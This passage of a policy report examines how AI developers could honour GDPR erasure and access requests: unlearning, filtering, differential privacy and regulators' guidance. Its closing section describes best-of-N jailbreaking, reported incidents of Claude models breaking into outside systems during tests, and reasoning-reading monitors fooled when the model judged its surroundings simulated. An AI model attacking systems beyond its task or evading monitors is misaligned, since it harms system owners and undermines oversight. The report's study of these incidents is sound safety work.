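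A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of imitation is known as distillation. It suggests a practical method: suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning technique, then distil the result into fresh weights. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a partly randomised copy of the suppressed model:

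new starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the weights do not change, and larger values of α erase more of them. At the strongest setting in small-scale tests, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining. That is far too expensive for a single erasure request. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones for customers could add the unlearning step at less extra cost, but the original large model would still contain the data.

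Other researchers choose where a model will store certain knowledge, before or during training, so that they can remove it later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of a model with 254 million weights for biology and trained it on the English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and the model also had to learn other subjects with that part switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering of the training data, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability, and it still worked well when articles had the wrong label. A smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories suggests why, since Spanish text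 without a label still changed mainly the part of the model reserved for Spanish.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this idea to several modules, one for each type of data, which the operator can switch on or off separately. Like FlexOlmo, it works with whole categories. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) comes closer to isolating a single person's data, because it directs individual memorised texts to their own removable neurons during training. In its simplified mathematical model, such a text can change only those neurons. A developer could in principle give Ines's post its own neurons, but would have to decide this before she asked for its deletion.

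In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by moving knowledge within a finished model. Their models consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They add new experts, train them on text about a hazardous subject, and train the original experts to work without them. Then they remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains. On a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, this reduced accuracy by 48.4 percentage points on questions about hazardous biology and by less than 3 points on general knowledge. After further training on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. With the best existing method, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2 per cent.

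This result comes nearest of those here to the scale of models in commercial use, but the design would need changes to handle erasure requests. Jin and colleagues keep the removed experts so that authorised users can still have the full model. A company responding to Ines's request would have to destroy those experts. It would also need either enough text about her to train them or a way to combine her data with that of everyone else who had asked for deletion. Either way, it would first have to collect in one place the information it had been asked to delete.

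### How far the tests resemble Ines's request

A real request would concern one private person whose data are scattered across the training data of a very large model. None of these experiments has all three features. In TOFU and the study by Hu and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights on details about invented people. MUSE uses published books and news. The methods that best resist further training were used to remove whole subjects or a language, and most were tested on models with well under a billion weights.

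Hu and colleagues trained their models until they reproduced every detail perfectly, and Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble* that models memorise text added late in training more readily than text added early. A single forum post from the middle of training would therefore probably leave less to recover. However, the researchers knew exactly which sentences to remove, while Ines's company could easily miss some.

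Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested the effect of such leftovers by fine-tuning a language model on questions and answers that included several paraphrases of the same content, then trying to remove only one version. Most methods failed to remove that version's influence, and the remaining paraphrases helped keep the information available. In a parallel test on images, even retraining from scratch had this problem. It would have the same problem in Ines's case if the company missed a reply that quoted her post.

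Another limit is that most researchers test a model right after unlearning, or after one round of further training, whereas a commercial model goes through many updates. The company would need to repeat its questions about Ines after each update, so it would have to keep a record of what it had promised to remove.

All of these experiments tested unlearning on datasets that researchers had chosen or built, so they do not show whether any provider uses it to answer requests from the public. If a company told Ines it had unlearned her post, it could point to existing methods that make her diagnosis hard to obtain through a chatbot. But if it had also published the model's weights, the results on further training and hidden answers would give her good reason to doubt that the diagnosis was gone.

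## Reducing personal data before training and blocking it in outputs

Changing a finished model is expensive, and the changes are hard to verify. Developers therefore have good reason to keep personal data out of the training text and to check a chatbot's answers before users see them. The EDPB covers both steps in its draft guidelines on web scraping. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that "once the model is trained, personal data cannot be easily deleted".

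### What the EDPB wants developers to leave out

A targeted scraper follows set criteria, such as copying only pages whose address ends in europa.eu. An untargeted scraper starts from a list of addresses and follows the links it finds, so the list keeps growing and the developer may not know what it has copied. The precise criteria the EDPB wants would push developers towards targeted scraping.

Before collecting data, a developer should also consider whether synthetic (artificially generated) data would do instead, map what it expects to collect, and filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or location data. It should avoid sites that signal opposition to scraping. The signal can be a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, or a robots.txt or ai.txt file listing what such visitors should not copy. After collection, the developer should search for personal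 details that have a recognisable format and, where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data or names with codes.

CNIL is firmer on two points. Developers must not scrape sites that use technical measures to block scraping, and they must immediately delete irrelevant data they collect by accident. CNIL also suggests excluding particularly sensitive sites, such as health forums, by default and letting people object before collection begins. Excluding such sites would have kept Ines's forum post out of the training data. The newspaper article would probably have stayed in, since it is freely accessible and the EDPB recommends reliable sources for accuracy.

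The consultation on the scraping draft has closed, but the EDPB may still change the text. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern online platforms, took just over a year to move from draft to final version, so developers may be working from the scraping draft well into 2027. In October the EDPB issued a four-page summary. Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026) reports that the summary keeps the checklists but drops the legal reasoning.

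Critics disagree about whether the draft is too strict or too lenient. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, thinks scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful and that the EDPB should say so more firmly. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers that scrape first and find buyers later. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* opposes turning robots.txt, a simple 30-year-old standard, into a legal barrier. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that robots.txt is a poor guide to what individuals want. The forum's operator wrote the file, and may have welcomed automated visitors so that patients could find the site through a search engine.

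Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that the EDPB expects a developer to define and filter the contents of an untargeted scrape in advance, while conceding that the developer may not know what it will contain. Sampling could give the developer some of this information. CNIL recommends small pilot studies, and a developer could copy a few hundred pages from a site, check how many mention someone's health, and then decide whether to take the rest.

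### Sensitive data collected by accident

Even a careful scraper will pick up some special category data, despite the prohibition in Article 9. The EDPB looks for an answer in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. The Court of Justice held there that the prohibition binds a search engine operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In the EDPB's view, this reasoning can extend to AI training in some cases. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists four conditions:

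- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not intend to collect special category data;
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the scrape would capture such data;
- the developer takes measures to prevent its dissemination.

PPC Land reports that the developer must also filter data before collection and afterwards delete any special category data it identifies, including at a person's request. During development, the developer must test whether anyone can extract such data and add output filters. After release, it must monitor the model's answers and strengthen the filters if sensitive details appear.

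A company that scraped a patient forum could hardly argue that health data was difficult to foresee. It might instead rely on the Article 9 exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, but Ines wrote under a username for other patients. The company's position would be stronger if the newspaper article had mentioned her epilepsy in passing.

Privacy World doubts that the comparison with search engines works at all. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, and anyone can check the removal, whereas a developer can only filter its model's outputs. The difference is real, but it does not necessarily support a complete ban on incidental collection. The Court tied the operator's duties to its capabilities, and a developer is most capable of removing sensitive data before training, so the same reasoning could support stricter filtering at that stage.

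### What filters catch and miss

A pattern filter recognises personal data by its form. A rule for Belgian mobile numbers, for instance, might look for ten digits beginning with 04. It would catch Ines's number in its usual form but miss one she had partly spelled out in words. It would also miss "I'm a physiotherapist in Ghent and I have epilepsy", which has no fixed format but reveals much more about her. Software that looks for names would not help with the forum post, because she signed it with a username.

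Filters also remove text that only looks personal. Suppose a collection contains a billion strings of digits, 10 million of them telephone numbers. A filter that catches 98 per cent of the telephone numbers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other strings would remove 9.8 million telephone numbers and 9.9 million other strings, such as map coordinates and part numbers. It would still miss 200,000 telephone numbers. A stricter rule would miss fewer telephone numbers but remove more of the text from which the model learns geography or engineering.

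Removing every name would do more damage, since the model could no longer learn who wrote a book or who governs a country. If the developer replaced names with codes, the model could still learn that Person 4821 is a physiotherapist with epilepsy, and someone who knew Ines might recognise her. If the developer used realistic substitute names instead, the model could associate epilepsy with a real person who has the substitute name.

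In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to people whose details remain in the training data. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts from ordinary web text and recorded every inserted address it wrote.

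When the researchers deleted those addresses and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model, the new model output addresses that the previous one had not. They repeated the cycle until, after four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To control for chance, they trained five more models without deleting anything. The models trained after a deletion output more new addresses in every comparison. The newly exposed addresses were already relatively easy for the first model to predict, which suggests they had been almost extractable from the start.

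Retraining without Ines's post might therefore expose another member of her forum. But this is not a reason to keep more data. Borkar and colleagues also trained models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10 per cent to all of them. With random sampling, training on the full set made the addresses in the first 10 per cent more than seven times as likely to appear in outputs. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more addresses revealed more of the earlier ones.

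Similar names explain part of this effect. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text containing the same names. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the later text with matching names and retrained the model, only 10 of these addresses could be extracted. Filtering out a whole category of data should therefore protect people better than deleting one person's data at a time. The experiment covered only email addresses and fine-tuning, so these effects may differ in size for health details or for training from scratch.

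### Differentially private training

Filters depend on recognising personal data. Differentially private training limits the influence of every piece of text, whether or not anyone has recognised it as personal. In the usual method, each training step has four parts:

1. The software computes separately how each piece of text in the batch would change the weights.
2. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit C.
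3. It adds up the changes and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

In symbols, the weights move in the direction opposite to

(1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

where gᵢ is the gradient for text i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and B is the batch size. An unusual post about a rare illness might otherwise produce a very large gradient. The limit stops it from having more effect than any other text, and the noise hides much of what remains.

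The guarantee has the same form as (ε, δ) unlearning, with the same limit of e^ε, except that it compares training with and without one unit of data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes post-processing invariance, a property that unlearning methods often lack. Later computation cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again, so compression or further training on unrelated text cannot undo the protection.

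Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained a Google model with 1 billion weights in this way from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If training without Ines's post had a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that readily names her illness, training with the post would have at most about a 7.4 per cent chance. An observer who started out 50 per cent sure that the post was in the training data could become at most about 88 per cent sure.

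However, the guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a whole document, because the developers split long documents across sequences. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If k sequences reveal the same fact, the general rule is to multiply ε by k.

| Sequences about Ines | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Upper limit if the chance without them is 1% |
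|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 55 | 55% |
| 3 | 403 | No useful limit |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No useful limit |

These are worst-case limits, and the real chance could be far lower. But Ines's forum post, a reply that quotes it and a colleague's blog post would be enough to deprive her of a useful guarantee. To protect her as a person, the developer would have to limit the combined influence of all the text about her, which again means sorting the collection by person. Conversation logs are easier to group by account, but this would not cover what one user writes about another.

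Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for copying by running the usual 50-token continuation test on roughly a million training passages. They found no exact or nearly exact matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. The test would not detect a short fact such as a diagnosis.

The protection made the model much less capable. On a set of trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, still listed only the 1-billion-weight version.

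Developers can reduce computation by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but this does not protect text that the model has already memorised. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning data leaked more when it resembled the original training text, even without any overlap. It recommends very strict settings, such as ε below 0.1.

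Differential privacy can also make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For recent articles about AI, software judged 37.7 per cent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent after differentially private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, but human reviewers found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's output.

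In further tests, the privately trained models learned a fact only after it had appeared several times in training. When they had not learned a fact, they produced false statements instead of leaving it out. A privately trained model might therefore not reveal Ines's epilepsy but say that she has a different illness, which would protect her confidentiality but conflict with the accuracy principle.

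### Output filters and name blocks

An output filter checks a reply before the user sees it. It may search for an exact name, look for a pattern such as a telephone number, or pass the text to a second model trained to recognise private information. If it finds a match, the service can delete the passage, ask the model for another answer or stop the reply. Many developers prefer filtering to changing the model's weights. According to *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK's data protection authority (the ICO), developers and industry groups mainly argued that retraining was impractical and that filters should deal with erasure and correction.

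ChatGPT users encountered a crude form of output blocking in late November 2024, when the chatbot stopped mid-reply when about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI removed the block and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including those of the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the American law professor Jonathan Turley, about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations.

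Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. If the company blocked "Ines Verhoeven", a novelist with the same name would disappear from the chatbot's answers about books, and Ines herself could not use the chatbot to draft a CV. Anyone could also disrupt the chatbot's summary of a web page by putting a blocked name on the page. By testing names one by one, users might even find out who had complained.

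If a public figure such as a minister could have their name blocked before an election, voters could not ask the chatbot about that person's record. A search engine can act more narrowly, by removing one link from the results for a name and leaving the others. An equivalent chatbot filter would block only statements that connect Ines with epilepsy and would still allow statements about, for example, her professional qualifications.

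But a more precise filter needs more personal data. To distinguish Ines from the novelist, it would need data showing that she is a physiotherapist in Ghent, and to block her diagnosis it would need the diagnosis itself. The company could instead block all statements about her health, which would not require the diagnosis but would also block harmless answers.

Even a simple name block requires the company to keep the name after an erasure request. The company could store the name as a hash, a code that software computes from it, and compare that with hashes of the names in each reply. This hides the name from anyone glancing at the list, but the company could still hash any name and check for a match, so the hash is still information about Ines. The filter would also miss "I. Verhoeven" or a misspelling. The company can justify keeping an entry because it needs one to carry out her request,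 but data minimisation limits the entry to what the filter uses and rules out using it for anything else.

Filters are also easy to get around. A user could ask about "the physiotherapist in Ghent who fell out with her employer", or ask the model to put spaces between the letters of the name. *SoK* treats content blocking as inadequate for large models. Privacy World argues that a filter should not count in the developer's favour under the legitimate interest test, because the data stay in the weights. This goes too far if Ines mainly fears that her patients will read about her illness, since a filter that stops most of them from seeing it reduces the harm.

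### Keeping data to test for bias and leaks

Removing personal data can make a model harder to check. If a developer deletes every mention of epilepsy from its records, it may be unable to find out whether the model gives worse advice to people with epilepsy or reveals their diagnoses. A developer might therefore argue that minimisation exposes people to some harms while protecting them from others.

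This objection is stronger against deleting every copy of the data than against removing it from the training collection. A developer can keep a separate test set, give only a few staff access and never train on it. The set can also be small. The developer would need about 1,060 independent cases in each group to detect a difference between an 8 per cent error rate in answers to people with epilepsy and a 5 per cent rate in answers to others. This assumes the usual statistical standards of a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developer could recruit volunteers, or use invented patients where realistic histories are enough. EU law sets conditions for using special category data in bias tests.

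Many leak tests can also use invented people. A developer can plant their biographies in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*, to measure a general rate of leakage. But testing whether a model leaks Ines's diagnosis still requires the diagnosis itself. If the developer kept her forum post in a restricted file to test future models, it would be holding the text she had asked it to erase, and it would need her agreement or one of the exceptions in Article 17.

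## What people receive when they ask for access

Before she asks for erasure, Ines Verhoeven may want to know what the company has. A letter asking for "everything you hold about me" contains four different requests:

- a copy of her account details and conversations;
- extracts from the training data that concern her;
- an account of what the model's weights hold about her;
- the source of a particular statement the chatbot has made about her.

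CNIL recommends that companies tell people how they interpreted a request, especially whether they looked at the training data or the model. Otherwise, someone could receive a file of their own chats and mistake it for a complete answer.

The chats are the easiest part to supply. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and found that all except DeepSeek explicitly treat both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as personal data. Those five could hardly leave conversations out of a copy of the user's data. But the copy would mostly contain things Ines already knows, because she typed them. It would not show whether the company had trained its model on her forum post.

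### Searching the training data

Under CNIL's procedure, the company first tells Ines what extra information would help it find her data, such as web addresses, a username or a photograph. It may use what she sends only to handle her request. It then searches the training collection and gives her the results in a form she can understand, including any labels and metadata attached to the text.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) documents one such search. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train any model. They later complained to the Dutch authority about the reply, and the case went to Ireland. In November 2024 OpenAI explained that it does not link information in its training data to particular people and does not index the data as a search engine would. It said it could search for a specific verified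 identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about a person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

An email address is a poor way to find someone in web text. If neither the forum post nor the newspaper article contains Ines's address, the company could truthfully report no match even if it held both.

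A developer could search more broadly without an index by scanning the whole collection. If the collection fills 60 terabytes, 100 computers each reading one gigabyte a second could scan it in ten minutes. The developer could run one scan a month for the names, usernames and web addresses of everyone who had requested access.

Sorting the results would take longer. A scan for "Ines Verhoeven" might return 400 pages, many of them about a novelist with the same name, and staff would have to read enough of each page to tell the two women apart. If they made a mistake, they would send one woman's information to the other.

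The company also has to check who is asking. *Amplifying Privacy* (2021) cites work by Boniface and colleagues on security risks in how companies authenticate people who request access. Ines's former employer could send a request in her name and receive her medical history. Controlling the email address on her account shows that the account is hers, but not that the forum post is. She could prove that she owns the username by using it to post a code from the company.

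### Questioning the model

CNIL thinks large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. It recommends that developers prepare prompts to test what a model has retained about someone. A developer may also ask Ines for prompts she believes reveal her data, such as the opening of the newspaper article.

If a company confirms that a model has memorised the data of someone requesting access, it must tell that person, and CNIL wants it to include examples of the outputs. If the company finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends saying that too. A company that still has the training data should confirm that it used the person's data in training and that the model may have retained them. A company that runs a model built by someone else should also tell the person where the model came from.

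The number of attempts determines how much a negative result is worth. Suppose the company asks the model about Ines's health n times and it never mentions epilepsy. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate q that is still compatible with this result is the solution of

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. The last column of the table gives the chance that a stranger making 1,000 attempts would see the diagnosis at least once if the true rate were q.

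| Company's attempts without a mention | Highest compatible rate | Stranger's chance in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

A hundred unsuccessful attempts therefore give little reassurance. A developer with the weights can avoid some of this work by directly calculating the probability of a particular answer, but both methods cover only the prompts that the developer tries. Membership inference, which CNIL mentions as another option, barely does better than chance for text that appeared once in training.

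For most private people, an honest company will have to answer that it found nothing but cannot rule out that the model memorised their data. They could judge that answer better if the company also gave them the prompts it used, the number of attempts, the model version and the results for invented people with similar names.

### Tracing a statement to its source

Article 15 entitles people to any available information about where their data came from. The word "available" limits this right considerably. CNIL does not require a developer that scraped public websites to keep the address of every page. A developer that cannot connect a source with a person may list all the sources it used. In the Irish case, OpenAI said it uses information publicly available on the internet. A reply like that would not help Ines find the websites she needs to write to.

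If the chatbot found the newspaper article through a web search and the company kept a record of that search, the company can give her the link. The company has no comparable record for a statement that came from the model's weights.

Asking the chatbot itself is no substitute for an access request. In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Gawronski (2023) represents the privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT told him that he was male and, when he asked how it knew, described analysing photographs and biographical information from several sources. Gawronski treats this as evidence of how ChatGPT arrived at the answer. But a chatbot produces explanations like any other reply, by predicting plausible text, so its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

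### When a company says it cannot identify someone

CNIL applies the Article 11 exemption, which covers controllers that cannot identify the person asking, to both training datasets and models. It accepts that a developer can show that it cannot identify people in a model, unless their data are obviously present, as in a model designed to output them. CNIL says this position reflects current technology and may change.

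Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this guidance could become a "dangerous loophole" for companies that want to escape requests. They also give the main counterargument, that auditing a model to find one person's data risks exposing other people's. They overstate Article 11 when they describe it as a ban on processing extra information to identify someone, since it only removes the duty to do so.

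How much a search intrudes on others depends on how the company carries it out. A permanent index connecting everyone in the training data with every page about them would be dangerous, because an employee, a hacker or a police force could look up anyone in it. To build it, the company would also have to identify millions of people who had made no request. These are good reasons not to require such an index, but they don't justify refusing to look for one forum post when Ines has supplied the address and username. That search reveals little about anyone else, and the company can delete the results once it has replied.

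Testing the model can be equally narrow. A prompt about Ines's employment dispute concerns few people besides her and her employer, whereas a prompt asking for the names of people in Ghent with epilepsy could expose many. A company can therefore reasonably cite Article 11 when someone asks it to find every trace of them, but has a weak case when they ask it to check a particular page. OpenAI's search for an email address shows that a company without an index of people can still look for one person.

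The criticism is stronger on enforcement. A company must show that it cannot identify someone, but only the company can see its training data. The Data Protection Commission recorded OpenAI's explanation and mentioned no test of it. It then invited the complainant to object, received no reply and closed the case as amicably resolved in May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request. It made no finding on whether a search for one email address had been enough.

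### Trade secrets and other people's rights

CRIF, an Austrian business that supplies information on people's creditworthiness, answered an access request with a summary. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a "copy" means a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the person's data, according to its press release on case C-487/21, *GDPR* (2023). This includes extracts from documents or databases, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise their other rights effectively.

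The ruling supports sending Ines the relevant sentences from the training data. If the company told her only that it held "health information from a web forum", she could not check whether the information was accurate or whether it came from her post or somebody's reply.

The ruling is harder to apply to weights. A copy of the model would be faithful but not intelligible, since Ines could learn nothing from 140 gigabytes of numbers. It would also give her the company's most valuable asset, along with anything the model had retained about other people. CNIL's examples of outputs are intelligible, but a few of them do not reproduce all the data. The Court has not decided whether such examples would be enough.

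Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* describes case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal its trade secrets. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court held in February 2025 that a threat to trade secrets does not in principle exclude the right of access. The controller must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then balances both sides' interests.

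The case concerned the logic of an automated decision, not the contents of a training collection. If the same approach applies to training data, an AI company could not reject Ines's request merely by calling its data confidential. The company would also have a stronger objection to disclosing a full list of its sources, which might help a competitor, than to disclosing three sentences about her, which reveal almost nothing about how it built its model.

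Other people's rights can justify removing details from a copy. If another forum member quoted Ines's post and then described their own seizures, the company could black out that description. The newspaper article also names her former employer, but hiding that name would protect nobody while the article remains online. The patient who mentioned Ines to the chatbot has a much stronger claim to confidentiality. The company might have to tell her what the message said about her without revealing who wrote it, and that could be impossible if only one patient knew the facts.

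A company may also refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, a ground that the European Commission has proposed to widen.

### Evidence on how companies respond

No published study appears to have sent access requests to a range of AI companies and counted the replies. Research on other kinds of organisation gives some idea of what to expect. *Amplifying Privacy* cites an earlier study in which 80 per cent of controllers eventually responded, but only half of those, or about 40 per cent of all controllers, did so within the legal time limit. In another study, fewer than half of the requests produced an adequate answer.

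*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares replies to access requests sent to Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Apple and WhatsApp with the companies' privacy policies and with replies from 2018. The requests concerned data linked to accounts, so the replies offer little evidence of how a company would search text scraped from the web.

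A single reply also does not show whether a company has left anything out. *Amplifying Privacy* recommends comparing many replies, from the same controller or from others in the same sector. A study of AI companies could go further and recruit volunteers whose web pages appear in a public training dataset, so that the researchers would know what a complete reply should contain.

The known replies all come from people who complained about OpenAI, so they cannot be used to calculate a response rate. Olejnik's correspondence is the most detailed. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI for all the information it had about him, including data from outside his account, and asked it to correct a paper's title and date in his biography. OpenAI first said it had dealt with the request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it could not make the correction,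 offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and attached a standard document on access requests.

Olejnik asked again about categories, sources and recipients. A message on 6 May contradicted itself on whether OpenAI made automated decisions about people, and OpenAI later corrected it. The last reply, on 7 June, gave general information about the models, the sources of personal data and OpenAI's affiliates. By Gawronski's account, Olejnik asked about himself and received mostly descriptions of the service. The first response is especially odd because blocking a name makes it harder for the person to find out what the model would say.

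*OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported that Poland's authority, which received Olejnik's complaint, expected to decide its ChatGPT investigation within weeks. A later article from the Cross-Border Data Forum found that no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision on GDPR breaches during ChatGPT's launch period. It suggested that the transfer of cases to Ireland may have stalled or absorbed them.

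### Name audits by outsiders

People can also test a chatbot themselves, without waiting for the company. Staufer describes an earlier tool, ProPILE, which gives a model all but one of a person's details and tests whether it can supply the missing one. ProPILE covers email addresses, telephone numbers, postal addresses, family relations and affiliations, but its developers evaluated it on only one model, with 1.3 billion weights. Another test, RWKU, covers only famous people. Staufer's own audit can cover 243 kinds of detail, including blood type, spouse and criminal convictions, but everyone in it has a Wikidata entry.

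The people most likely to use such a tool are less prominent. Staufer cites figures that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links from search results, 84 per cent of them from private individuals. Staufer and Morehouse ran the largest test on ordinary names, with 303 EU residents, but could not fully separate memorised facts from good guesses.

An outsider can show Ines what a chatbot says about her but usually cannot tell her why. The company can compare the answer with its training data, check whether the chatbot used a web search, and calculate probabilities from the weights. An access request is valuable mainly because it could oblige the company to run these checks and share the results.

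### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about ChatGPT's statements about individuals. It filed the first with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for the complainant. The complaint covers both the error and the complainant's inability to get access to the data behind it.

The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that OpenAI sent a further reply to the access request in June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete. In July the Austrian authority withheld a letter from OpenAI as confidential, then confirmed in August that it was not confidential. In September the authority concluded that Austria could not decide the case alone. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish authority took it up in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases,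 still showed the complaint as pending 2 years and 5 months after filing.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the story had his home town, Trondheim, and his number of sons right, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply.

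noyb based this complaint on the accuracy principle rather than on the right of access. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that whether such inventions count as personal data depends on whether they appear fictional or factual. The story about Holmen, with its date, place and prison sentence, certainly appears factual.

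An access request might have helped to explain the true details in the story about Holmen, which could have come from text about him in the training data or from chance. A chatbot is unlikely to guess all of them correctly for one particular person, but very many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those who get a disturbing mixture of truth and invention are the most likely to complain. OpenAI could search its training data for Holmen's name and test the model version that wrote the story. Testing the current chatbot would be less informative, because OpenAI has since added web search.

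The Irish authority had taken over the case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 1 year and 8 months after filing. Neither complaint has yet led to a decision on how far a company must search its training data or test its model to answer one person's request.

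## Conversation logs, abuse monitoring and red-team records

Ines can delete her message about a change of medication from her chat history herself. Whether she can also have the flagged copy deleted from the company's self-harm case file depends on why the company keeps that copy and how long it needs it.

### What investigators use the records for

A conversation log usually contains the user's messages, the model's replies, timestamps and an account identifier. Abuse-monitoring files add scores from automated classifiers and sometimes a reviewer's notes. Developers also keep transcripts of their own tests, which record each action a model took and often the reasoning it wrote before acting.

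Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many messages together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tries 500 has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A failed attempt looks like any other refused request, so a monitor that discards each message after checking it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, adds the case of stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of how the real customer normally behaves.

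Investigators also need records to find out what a model did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but had missed some. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no other case as serious, which it could not have established if it had deleted most of the transcripts.

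Anthropic used the same transcripts to repeat parts of the incidents, restarting the models at chosen points and changing the evidence to see whether they still attacked. It also ran newer monitors on the old transcripts. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. A summary would not have exposed this weakness, which depended on the model's exact words.

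Providers can also train new detectors on flagged conversations. On a help page from October 2025, Anthropic lists this use separately from the training that users can choose to allow.

### How long providers keep conversations

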